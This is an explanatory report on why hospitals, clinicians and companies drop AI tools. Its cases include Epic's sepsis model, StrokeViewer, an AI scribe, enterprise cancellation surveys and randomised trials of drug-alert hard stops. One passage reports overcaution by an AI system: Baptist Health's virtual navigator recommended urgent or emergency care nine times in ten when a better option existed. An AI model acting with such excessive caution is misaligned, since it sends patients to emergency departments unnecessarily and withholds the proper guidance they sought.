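Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It gives a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

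Independent researchers then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, and it performed poorly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its positive predictions were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%.

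Wong and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

The alerts were also a burden. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have become less accurate because the patients had changed, or that the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for an overstretched staff. Michigan later resumed live alerts from the original model before switching to the new version.

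Epic released that version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, with the old model running in the background for comparison. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set both models to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those the old model flagged.

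The revision roughly doubled the share of correct warnings, but at least 74% of the flagged patients still did not have sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence about 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case beginning within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss many more patients. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so it may perform worse at hospitals that don't.

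Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and they found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the total. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when muting was simulated in another health system, the new model's performance fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and muting the repeats then hides a later alert that would have been useful. That system used the untuned version, so the loss might be smaller elsewhere. Even so, a hospital that mutes alerts to stop its nurses ignoring them could lose much of the protection the alerts provide.

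MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems in the validation, now sends interruptive alerts from its sepsis algorithm only to clinical pharmacists, who want them, HealthLeaders reports. Emergency doctors see the risk score in a part of the chart they already look at.

No source reports how many hospitals stopped using the model. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. By then, several research groups had published evidence that the original performed poorly. Some of the organisations still using it may have found a way to make it useful, but evidence that a tool works badly is not enough to make every hospital stop using it.

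### A stroke tool withdrawn after one year

Hospitals seldom publish their reasons for dropping an AI tool. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail why Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands dropped StrokeViewer, which its radiology department tried from January to December 2021. The tool looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. These blockages can cause a stroke, and doctors have little time to treat them.

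The researchers compared the tool's results with an experienced neuroradiologist's reading of 491 scans. The tool correctly located 56 of 81 blockages, or 69%. It located 31 of 34 in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery but only 19 of 38 in the second, which radiologists also find harder. Most rival products did not cover the second segment.

Radiologists miss an estimated 6% to 20% of blockages, while the tool missed 31%. The tool may still have been useful, because software that misses more than a radiologist can catch some blockages that a tired radiologist overlooks. The study did not measure how well the radiologists did with and without the tool. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that in an earlier study of another detection tool, radiologists saw no value in it even though it improved their performance.

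Using StrokeViewer also took an extra step. The tool emailed the radiologists when a result was ready, and they had to open the result in a web browser because the department had chosen not to send results automatically to its image archive. Log-ins fluctuated and tended to fall during the year. The radiologists rated the tool as easy to use, but their confidence in diagnosing blockages stayed at 7.9 out of 10. In December, they rated how much they would miss it at an average of 3.8 out of 10.

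But when the survey asked whether the department should keep the tool, seven of the 17 respondents said yes and five said no. Three were neutral, and two wanted it only for research or sharing images. The department still stopped using it to detect blockages, citing the missed blockages, the fluctuating use, the survey results and a price that the Dutch health system did not reimburse. It remained open to a better product. The department might have kept a cheaper tool with the same accuracy, or one that showed its results directly to the radiologists, but the study gives no way to separate these causes.

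### Tools that American health systems retired in 2025

Reports of more recent retirements give much less detail. For *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, Becker's Hospital Review asked executives what they had dropped. Baptist Health South Florida ended a virtual navigator meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care even though the patient had a better option. Such excessive caution sends people to emergency departments unnecessarily, even though it may look safe.

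City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial AI tool for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch, a case of nonadoption, when it proved far more complex to install than promised. Mahaska Health in Iowa gave up isolated pilots that were unproven in clinical work or likely to duplicate features Epic was planning.

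Executives gave these explanations to a trade magazine, and they have reasons to present a cancelled purchase as prudent. In the same article, John Muir Health in California reported pilots with poor adoption and disappointing results, but kept them because the vendors were still improving the products.

### One GP's account

An individual clinician can also stop using a tool that works as designed. *I Was an Enthusiastic Early Adopter of AI Scribes* describes how benngooch, a GP in England with a background in digital leadership, gave up an AI scribe after 18 months of daily use. It is one person's account, written with help from an AI assistant.

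The GP had no complaint about the tool's governance and found no factual errors in the note the essay describes. But because the scribe recorded everything, the GP began to let patients talk for longer, and consultations overran. The GP put off deciding what mattered until reviewing the note, often at the end of a session already running half an hour late. At follow-up appointments six weeks later, the GP did not recognise the notes. They were accurate but did not show what had worried the GP at the time.

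The GP also ended up with more documented problems per consultation than one doctor could safely manage. It is hard to say whether the scribe was unsafe, took too much work to check, or didn't suit this doctor's way of thinking. A psychiatrist who commented on the essay had used a scribe for nine months without this trouble, but still took notes and always wrote the summary by hand.

### Unsafe, over-guarded or neither

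Clinicians and hospitals may stop using an AI tool because it is unsafe or they fear it is, because its safeguards are too burdensome, or for reasons unrelated to safety.

Reasons unrelated to safety seem to be the most common. In the GP survey, these were lack of practice support, unavailability, cost and lack of benefit. Respondents could choose several reasons, so the number who gave at least one of these four is somewhere between 44 and 101 of the 136 (32% to 74%). FMOL and Mahaska also retired tools for reasons unrelated to safety.

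The next reason is actual or feared harm. Between 38 and 75 of the GPs (28% to 55%) cited liability, general concerns, an official request to stop or bad press. This range overlaps with the previous one, so the survey can't clearly show which group is larger, and some GPs will be in both. "Harm" is also a loose label for these answers, since a doctor who worries about being sued may think the scribe is perfectly safe for patients. Among the institutions, Radboud's missed blockages and Baptist Health's bad referrals fit the label best, though price or low use also counted against each tool. City of Hope worried about patients' data.

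Burdensome safeguards account for the fewest recorded departures, but hardly anyone has asked about them. The GP survey didn't list time spent checking notes as a reason for stopping, so a GP who stopped because of it might have ticked "lack of perceived benefits" or "other". The clearest institutional example, Michigan's pause in sepsis alerts, was temporary. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, reviewed 20 trials of decision support and found that clinicians complied with 17% to 74% of its advice. They attribute this partly to alert fatigue and unclear override procedures, but clinicians can ignore a tool's advice without abandoning the tool.

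Some cases belong in two groups. An inaccurate warning system is unsafe because it misses patients, and burdensome because it interrupts staff about the wrong ones. Michigan's nurses complained about the number of alerts, and a more accurate model might have produced fewer. Official rules create a similar overlap. In June 2025 NHS England told GPs to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards for data management and patient safety. A GP who stopped in response may have given up a dangerous product, or a good one whose supplier had not completed the required paperwork.

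We can't tell from the institutional cases how often hospitals abandon clinical AI tools, because nobody seems to keep a public count of the ones they retire. Figures on total use don't help much. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*, found that the number of AI implementations reported by Dutch radiology departments grew from 19 in 2020 to 68 in 2022, even though fewer departments answered the survey. Those totals don't show withdrawals like Radboud's. A count of retirements would also leave out hospitals that keep a tool they should have dropped, perhaps including some of the organisations still running Epic's original sepsis model.

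## Why companies cancel AI projects

Hospitals publish very little about the AI tools they retire, but new figures on AI failure at companies in general appear often, ranging from 18% to 95%. Most of these figures describe pilots that managers ended, not tools that employees stopped using, and most come from firms that sell research, software or advice about AI.

### The 42% figure

The most quoted figure comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production (ordinary use) rose from 17% to 42% in a year. It also reports that the average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small trials of whether an idea works. S&P sells this kind of research by subscription.

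The figures come from an online survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe. S&P asked them what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept their organisation abandoned before production, "to the best of your knowledge", so each answer is one employee's estimate. The figures exclude tools that reached production and then fell out of use.

Both survey figures are also from well before today's models. S&P collected the answers behind the 42% in October and November 2024, though CIO Dive (2025) and *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) presented it as a result for 2025. The earlier figure of 17% dates from late 2023.

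The rise is far too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for the main figures is about three percentage points. But a threshold like "most" can exaggerate a change. If every company abandoned 48% of its pilots one year and 52% the next, the share abandoning most of them would jump from 0% to 100%. The text of S&P's report gives the average only for the later survey, so we can't tell how much the typical company changed.

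S&P plausibly blames the rush to adopt generative AI, but its data offer little support for this. S&P asked about all kinds of AI projects, not just generative ones, and companies that gave weight to fast delivery when choosing projects did not have noticeably higher failure rates.

Later writers have misreported these figures. The software company Anaconda states that the average organisation abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept, "up from 17%", but the 17% is a share of companies, not of projects. Singh (2026), who co-founded a company that sells AI systems, drops the word "most" in *42% of Companies Abandoned Their AI Projects in 2025* and adds that most of the other 58% have nothing in production either. Yet in the same S&P survey, 60% of organisations investing in AI had already put generative AI into use.

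### The 95% and the 80%

Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, published the 95% figure in July 2025. According to Deerfield Green's *Enterprise AI data brief*, the group claimed that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. The brief describes the evidence as 52 interviews with executives and results measured over six months, and notes that critics have questioned the method. According to Singh, the group also reviewed 300 AI deployments.

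A pilot can fail this test without anyone cancelling it. Suppose an assistant saves each of 200 employees two hours a week, and they spend the time answering customers more carefully. The company's costs stay the same and its revenue may not change for a year, so the assistant counts among the 95% even if everyone uses it daily. More recently, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, and reported a similar gap in *The state of AI in 2026*. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit.

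The 80% figure is often credited to RAND, an American research institute. Deerfield Green says RAND found that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. But Singh says RAND's evidence came from 65 data scientists. Interviews with 65 people can explain a lot about why projects go wrong, but they can't establish what share of all AI projects fail or how that share compares with other IT projects. The 80% therefore needs another source, and the study is best used only for the causes it identifies.

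### Gartner's forecasts

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. It expected the causes to be poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value.

That deadline has passed. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* now puts the share at 50% or more and gives the same four causes in almost the same words. It mentions an analysis of hundreds of implementations but does not explain how Gartner chose them or calculated the percentage. The forecast of "at least 30%" probably came true, since S&P's average for late 2024 was 46%, although S&P counted all kinds of AI. But the forecast was easy to meet because any share from 30% to 100% would have satisfied it.

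In a second forecast, which can't be checked yet, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. AlgeriaTech treats a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, mentioned in the same press release, as the basis of the forecast. But the poll covered investment in agents, not cancellation. It found that 19% of attendees' organisations had invested significantly and 42% conservatively.

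Gartner (2026) has since added a third forecast, that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. Unlike the similar second forecast, this one is about companies rather than projects, so a company with fifty agents would count if it reduced the autonomy of one.

### Have cancellations risen or fallen?

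S&P repeated its survey for 2026 but published a different measure. S&P Global (2026) reports that companies had terminated an average of 26% of the AI initiatives they started in the previous 12 months. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports from the same survey that 37% of initiatives were live and delivering value. The remaining 37% or so were still in development, only partly deployed, or live without delivering much value.

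The 46% and 26% figures don't show that cancellations fell, because the earlier one covers proofs of concept, the riskiest stage, while the later one covers initiatives in general. The later figure is also likely to rise, since a project that began a month before the survey had little time to be cancelled, and some of the unfinished 37% presumably will be.

The new survey does separate pilots from working tools, at least for energy companies. These companies had terminated 34% of their initiatives, including 9% that they decommissioned after deployment. Another 37% were live and delivering value, so at least 46% had reached deployment. The companies had therefore decommissioned at most about one in five of their deployed initiatives within the year. These figures are still managers' estimates, but they are the closest any of the company surveys comes to measuring how often organisations abandon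 AI tools.

Other surveys from 2026 give very different numbers:

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner (2026) | 782 IT infrastructure leaders | AI use cases that failed outright | 20% |
| *AI Rollback* (2026), on a CambrianEdge.ai report | Organisations | Abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | 18% |
| PPC Land (2026), on a KPMG survey | 2,145 senior leaders | Narrowed, delayed or paused agents when costs exceeded value | Nearly half |
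| Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* | Firms | Abandoned AI projects over unclear goals | Over half |
| Mitchell (2026), in *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, on an Orgvue survey | Over 1,100 senior decision-makers | Projects failed or still in pilot | 78% |

Orgvue, a software vendor, reached 78% by adding the 35% of organisations that reported failures to the 43% whose projects were still in pilot and so hadn't failed. KPMG, which sells AI services, likewise counted delays and pauses along with cuts.

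Much of the remaining variation between surveys comes from whether they count projects or companies. Gartner's infrastructure survey counted both. Respondents said 20% of use cases failed outright, and 57% of respondents had seen at least one failure. If each project independently has a 20% chance of failing, a company with four projects has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of at least one failure. Nearly all large companies running dozens of pilots will have cancelled at least one.

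There is better evidence that use is growing. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, and the share still experimenting fell from 32% to 22%. But Tinkoff and colleagues give no cancellation rate, and growth in use doesn't rule out frequent cancellations, because a company can scale one tool while dropping several others.

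We can't tell whether the cancellation rate has fallen as models improved, because the only like-for-like comparison, S&P's, ends in 2024. Official statistics don't settle the question. The US government figure on predictive AI in hospitals, for example, counts the hospitals that use it, not the projects they cancelled. Better models could even raise the rate, since pilots become cheaper to start and companies may attempt harder tasks. Infrastructure leaders in Gartner's survey reported failures most often in ambitious projects, such as systems meant to repair themselves, and successes most often in ordinary IT support.

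Executives' stated intentions don't help much either. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that only 6% of 2,360 executives would pull back on AI investment if current initiatives did not pay off in 2026. A few months later, HCAMag's *7 in 10 employers ready to cut AI budgets* reported that nearly 70% of employers were prepared to cut their AI budgets if they missed their goals for the year. Being prepared to cut a budget is a weaker commitment than saying one would, which may explain part of the gap.

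### When cancelling is sound practice

A high cancellation rate can mean that a company is running its pilots properly. Suppose a full rollout costs $5 million, at the low end of the range Gartner gave for generative AI in 2024. The company thinks an idea has a one in five chance of being worth $15 million. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Rolling it out straight away loses $2 million on average, because a fifth of $15 million is $3 million. Now suppose a $500,000 pilot reveals whether the idea works. The company pays for every pilot but spends the $5 million only on the one idea in five that succeeds, which earns $10 million after the rollout cost. On average, the company gains $1.5 million per idea while canceling 80% of them.

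Real pilots are less reliable than this. A pilot with clean data and keen volunteers may succeed even though the full rollout would fail, and a pilot of a good idea may fail because the task was badly chosen. Deloitte, which also sells AI consulting, warns in *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) that a project estimated at three months can take 18 months once the company has to connect it to existing systems.

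The failure rate of AI projects depends on whether one counts attempts or initiatives. The chief executive of Tines, a company that makes workflow software, told Lazzaro that the team had 70 failures in a year on a single AI initiative before it succeeded. That is a failure rate of 99% if one counts attempts (70 out of 71), but zero if one counts initiatives. The main technical difficulty was making the product secure and private enough for clients, so at least some of those failures presumably kept unsafe versions from reaching them.

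Gartner (2026) offers some evidence that cancelling projects is associated with better results. In a survey of 1,303 people, companies that constantly tracked returns, managed AI as a portfolio and regularly reassessed weak projects, moving or ending their funding, reported positive returns in 81% of their AI initiatives. This is a correlation, and the rate may be high partly because cancelled projects are no longer counted. If a company with five good projects and five bad ones drops four of the bad ones, its reported success rate rises from 50% to 83% without any project improving.

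Ending a pilot also differs from employees giving up on a working tool. A manager ends a pilot on a known date, usually before anyone relies on it. Employees stop using a tool one at a time, often without telling anyone, while official records still list the deployment as successful.

### Employees and workplace assistants

The company surveys provide much weaker evidence on this second kind of loss. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in August and September 2025. It reports that the share of workers with access to approved AI tools grew from under 40% to around 60% in a year, but that fewer than 60% of those with access used the tools in their daily work, about the same as a year earlier.

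Together, these figures suggest that daily users rose from at most about 24% of all workers to at most about 36%. That growth is substantial, but new users may be masking the loss of earlier ones, as in the Spanish scribe totals. Daily figures also miss people who use an assistant less often but haven't abandoned it, such as someone who uses it every Friday to write a report.

These figures are also leaders' impressions. Deloitte's respondents were all directly involved in their companies' AI initiatives, so they may overestimate how much the tools are used. They estimated that 21% of non-technical workers prefer not to use AI but will if required, and that 4% actively avoid it. Some of the 21% may open an assistant only when a manager is tracking usage.

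Gartner lists falling use as one consequence of introducing a tool badly, but gives no rate. None of these surveys uses logs to track the same employees over time, so they can't show how many stop using a workplace assistant or whether its safeguards were a reason.

### The reasons companies give

Cost and unclear value come up in nearly every survey. Tinkoff and colleagues report that about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was limiting AI use because of operating costs. An IT manager at a manufacturer told S&P Global that the team kept "pushing the brakes" on executives' AI plans, partly because a paid product seemed no better than the free version of ChatGPT.

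Poor data and missing skills are also common reasons for cancelling projects. Among infrastructure leaders who had setbacks, 38% told Gartner that skill gaps persistently held them back, and 38% said poor or limited data directly caused a project to fail. In health care, a survey of 67 non-profit US health systems found that immature AI tools were the most commonly cited barrier to deployment, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. That survey was peer-reviewed, unlike the consultancies' own surveys.

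Privacy and security rank at or near the top in surveys that list them. In late 2024, 38% of S&P's respondents named data privacy as a challenge in adopting generative AI, and the same share named security. De Lima and colleagues report that in the 2026 survey, 51% named privacy and security concerns as a limitation of generative AI models, ahead of accuracy at 46%. The increase means little because the later survey combined privacy and security into one answer and asked a different question.

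A company may worry about privacy, spend three months on a secure setup and go ahead, so an obstacle doesn't always lead to cancellation. The most direct evidence that one can is another finding in S&P Global's 2025 report. A fifth of respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused their organisation to cancel a project or had made one fail, and another 32% said it had caused delays, changes in scope or reduced value. These are respondents' own judgements, but they suggest that some projects end because the organisation lacks people who can make a tool safe.

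Companies with fewer abandoned projects were also more likely to consider compliance and risk when choosing what to build, by more than ten percentage points. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) similarly associates better outcomes with strong governance and with uses that keep a person involved. Early attention to risk might prevent late cancellations. Well-run companies might equally be better both at considering risk and at completing projects, or they might reject risky ideas before the proof-of-concept stage, so those ideas are never counted as abandoned projects.

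### Too risky or too restricted?

None of these surveys separates projects that companies cancelled because the tool was too risky from those they cancelled because safeguards had made it too limited or too slow. A manager might give "data privacy" as the reason for cancelling an assistant that could leak customer records, or for cancelling one that couldn't answer most questions because the privacy team had barred it from reading those records.

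Some answers about data may be ambiguous in the same way. S&P Global reports in its article on energy companies that 15% of organisations with data access problems said the problems had halted an initiative or led to its failure. Old, incompatible systems probably caused many of these cases, but access rules that protect sensitive data could have caused others.

Risk and limited usefulness can also be hard to separate in principle. De Lima and colleagues quote a small Italian electrical manufacturer that could not use AI on confidential projects because it believed ChatGPT would own anything typed into it. That restriction left the company with few uses for the tool. A version with stronger privacy guarantees might have solved both problems.

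Gartner comes closest to naming both too much freedom and too little as causes. In ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, Gartner analyst Shiva Varma says companies treat agents as "either locked down or fully trusted" and calls this the root cause of failure. But Varma was explaining a forecast that combines all demoted or decommissioned agents in one 40% figure, without estimating how many fall under each cause.

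Internal approval can also be a burden. Lazzaro reports that reviewing each new AI tool was wearing out the governance team at Netskope, a cybersecurity company. So Netskope had business units do the first round of review, leaving the governance team to ask more specific questions. That reduces the team's workload without removing the check, though a marketing department that wants a tool may review it less strictly than the governance team would.

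Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking survey respondents whether more controls or fewer would have led the company to keep each cancelled project.

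## Warnings and hard stops in hospital ordering systems

Prescribing software in hospitals records what doctors do after each warning, so researchers don't have to rely on managers' impressions. They have studied these records since at least 2000, and in a few trials they randomly assigned some doctors to get a stricter warning. This is the longest measured record of safety friction. But because the software is usually compulsory, the records can show doctors dismissing a warning or a hospital removing it, and hardly ever a doctor abandoning the whole tool.

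### From order to alert

Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Ibuprofen, like other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. The software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, finds the pair on a list of known interactions and opens a warning over the order form. As *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains, these warnings describe the interaction and its possible harm. Many also advise the doctor to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop one of the drugs. Other alerts check the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function or existing prescriptions for the same drug.

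Designers also choose when the alert appears. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested a warning about risky drugs for patients with sudden kidney injury. The warning appeared when a clinician opened the ordering screen, at most once every 24 hours for each clinician. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* (Ramirez, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied a hard stop tied to closing the patient's chart.

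Alerts differ in how easily a doctor can continue with an order. A passive alert displays information and requires no response. A doctor can dismiss a soft stop, though some require a reason. A hard stop blocks the order unless someone else gives permission, and some hard stops can't be overridden at all.

Studies define "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently. In their 2018 review of hard stops, Powers and colleagues at Yale count an alert as a soft stop if the doctor can proceed after entering a reason, according to TechTarget's summary, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that prescribers must answer before they can move on. A pop-up that requires a reason could therefore count as a soft stop in the Yale review and a hard stop in the North Carolina study.

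### How often doctors override warnings

Doctors override most drug warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Two later reviews pooled results for drug interaction warnings alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports a rate of 90%, and O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8%.

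The ten-point gap between the pooled figures matters less than the variation within each review. Individual studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. By a standard measure, 100% of the variation in the 2024 review reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The pooled figures are therefore a poor guide to what to expect at any particular hospital.

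One reason for the variation is that some systems produce far more warnings than others. Powers and colleagues wrote that 6% to 8% of all orders set off an alert. At two Saudi hospitals, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients and 38 for every 100 ordered for outpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Clinicians there overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% the record contained no reason.

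### Why most overrides can be correct

Even careful doctors using an ordinary warning system can have a high override rate. Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, 10 of which are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and lets 90% of the safe ones through without a warning (its specificity).

- Of the 10 dangerous orders, it flags 9 and misses 1.
- Of the 990 safe orders, it wrongly flags 99.
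- It therefore produces 108 alerts, of which 9 are right. That is 8%, a share called the positive predictive value.

A doctor with perfect judgement would override the 99 false alarms and obey the other nine alerts, for an override rate of 92%. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have a rate of 100%, only eight percentage points higher. A doctor who obeyed nine alerts picked at random would also have a rate of 92%, but would on average stop fewer than one of the nine dangerous orders that the software had caught.

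Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because only 10 of 109 alerts (9%) would be right. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the total to about 19 alerts, nearly half of them right. The result also depends on how rare dangerous orders are. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's health care research agency, cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain an error but only about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. If 1 order in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of the alerts in the example would be right.

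AHRQ reports that the positive predictive value of alerts varies tenfold with their type and setting. It is higher when the software uses data about the individual patient.

Several research teams have asked pharmacists or doctors to review patients' records and judge whether overrides were appropriate. In the individual studies that Poly and colleagues tabulate, the judges approved of 83% to 100% of allergy overrides but 0% to 84% of drug interaction overrides. The review's abstract gives somewhat wider ranges. Two judges in the same study usually agreed with each other, but one intensive care study found none of its interaction overrides appropriate and another found 82% appropriate. Doctors may really have behaved that differently, but each study also used its own criteria for an appropriate override.

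*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly sampled eight overrides of interaction warnings from each clinician and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Even these clinicians were usually right to override, although their practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

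An override can be "appropriate" even when the warning was correct. Doctors' most common explanations for overrides include "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before". A doctor can accept that two drugs interact, prescribe both and order extra blood tests. The log shows the same "will monitor" entry whether or not the doctor orders those tests.

### Alert fatigue is hard to pin down

Some overrides probably do come from alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. But few studies measure fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues found so few working definitions of it that they had to widen their search to any measure of alerts that reviews reported. The most common was the number of alerts, used in 12 of the 22 reviews.

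The definition matters because different problems need different remedies. Ray and colleagues discuss a study of outpatient clinics by Nanji and colleagues, in which interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions rather than grown tired of alerts in general. If so, Ray and colleagues argue, making the severity of interaction warnings clearer might help more than showing fewer of them, which could remove warnings that patients need.

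Ray's test for fatigue is whether doctors override every type of alert at about the same rate, and the figures that Poly and colleagues collected can be used to apply it. In the clinics that Nanji and colleagues studied, override rates ranged from 24.4% for one type of alert to 85% for another, so doctors were evidently still choosing which alerts to override. At a hospital that Straichman and colleagues studied, the rate for every type fell between 92.1% and 96%, and doctors overrode major interaction warnings as often as the rest. This could be fatigue, but attentive doctors would also override all types at similar rates if almost every type were usually wrong, and a pharmacist judged 84.5% of that hospital's overrides appropriate. Comparing override rates therefore can't show whether doctors are fatigued without a check on whether the alerts were right.

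Alert fatigue should also make responses worse over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked warnings about patients whose genes cause them to break down certain painkillers slowly, and found no significant change in acceptance over five years. Clinicians accepted 60% of the warnings in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. They accepted 96% (912 of 949) when the patient had not already taken such a painkiller, but only 40% when the patient had, so they were apparently reading the warnings and checking them against the patient's history. The alert was unusually specific and appeared 2,361 times in five years, so the result may not apply to a hospital that shows three warnings for every drug.

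### Two randomised trials at the same hospitals

Override records can't show what would have happened with a stronger or weaker warning. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in two randomised trials that began in August 2006 and were published in 2010. Both trials involved resident physicians and nurse practitioners at the university's hospitals, so many of the same people probably took part in both.

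The first trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), randomised 1,963 clinicians. When clinicians in one group ordered warfarin together with an NSAID, they got a custom alert that required a response. The alert asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry on Veeva. The control group got the software's standard passive alert.

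The stronger alert did not help. Clinicians responded as intended, by not reordering the drug that triggered the alert, to 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, but it makes it unlikely that asking for a reason would have greatly improved prescribing.

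*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reported the second trial, which had very different results. The trial tested what Strom called a "nearly hard stop" for orders of warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that also raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. In a news release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom described this as one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

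The team randomised 1,981 clinicians. Those in the stricter group saw a message that the system could not process the order if they ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two permitted ways past this block. The clinician could state in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which threatens people with weak immune systems, including some with HIV. Otherwise, the clinician had to bypass the software and phone the pharmacist.

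Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%). This is causal evidence that the block changed what clinicians ordered.

The trial's measure may have made the control group look somewhat worse than it was. The trial counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the control group got the hospitals' usual protection, a phone call from a pharmacist. If the pharmacist called half an hour later and the clinician then cancelled the order, the trial would still have recorded a failure.

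The block also delayed treatment that four patients in the stricter group needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. The hospitals abandoned the near-hard stop and kept the pharmacists' calls. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

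Before the trial, the same board had objected that it would be unethical to give the control group only the pharmacist's call, because it thought the block was obviously beneficial.

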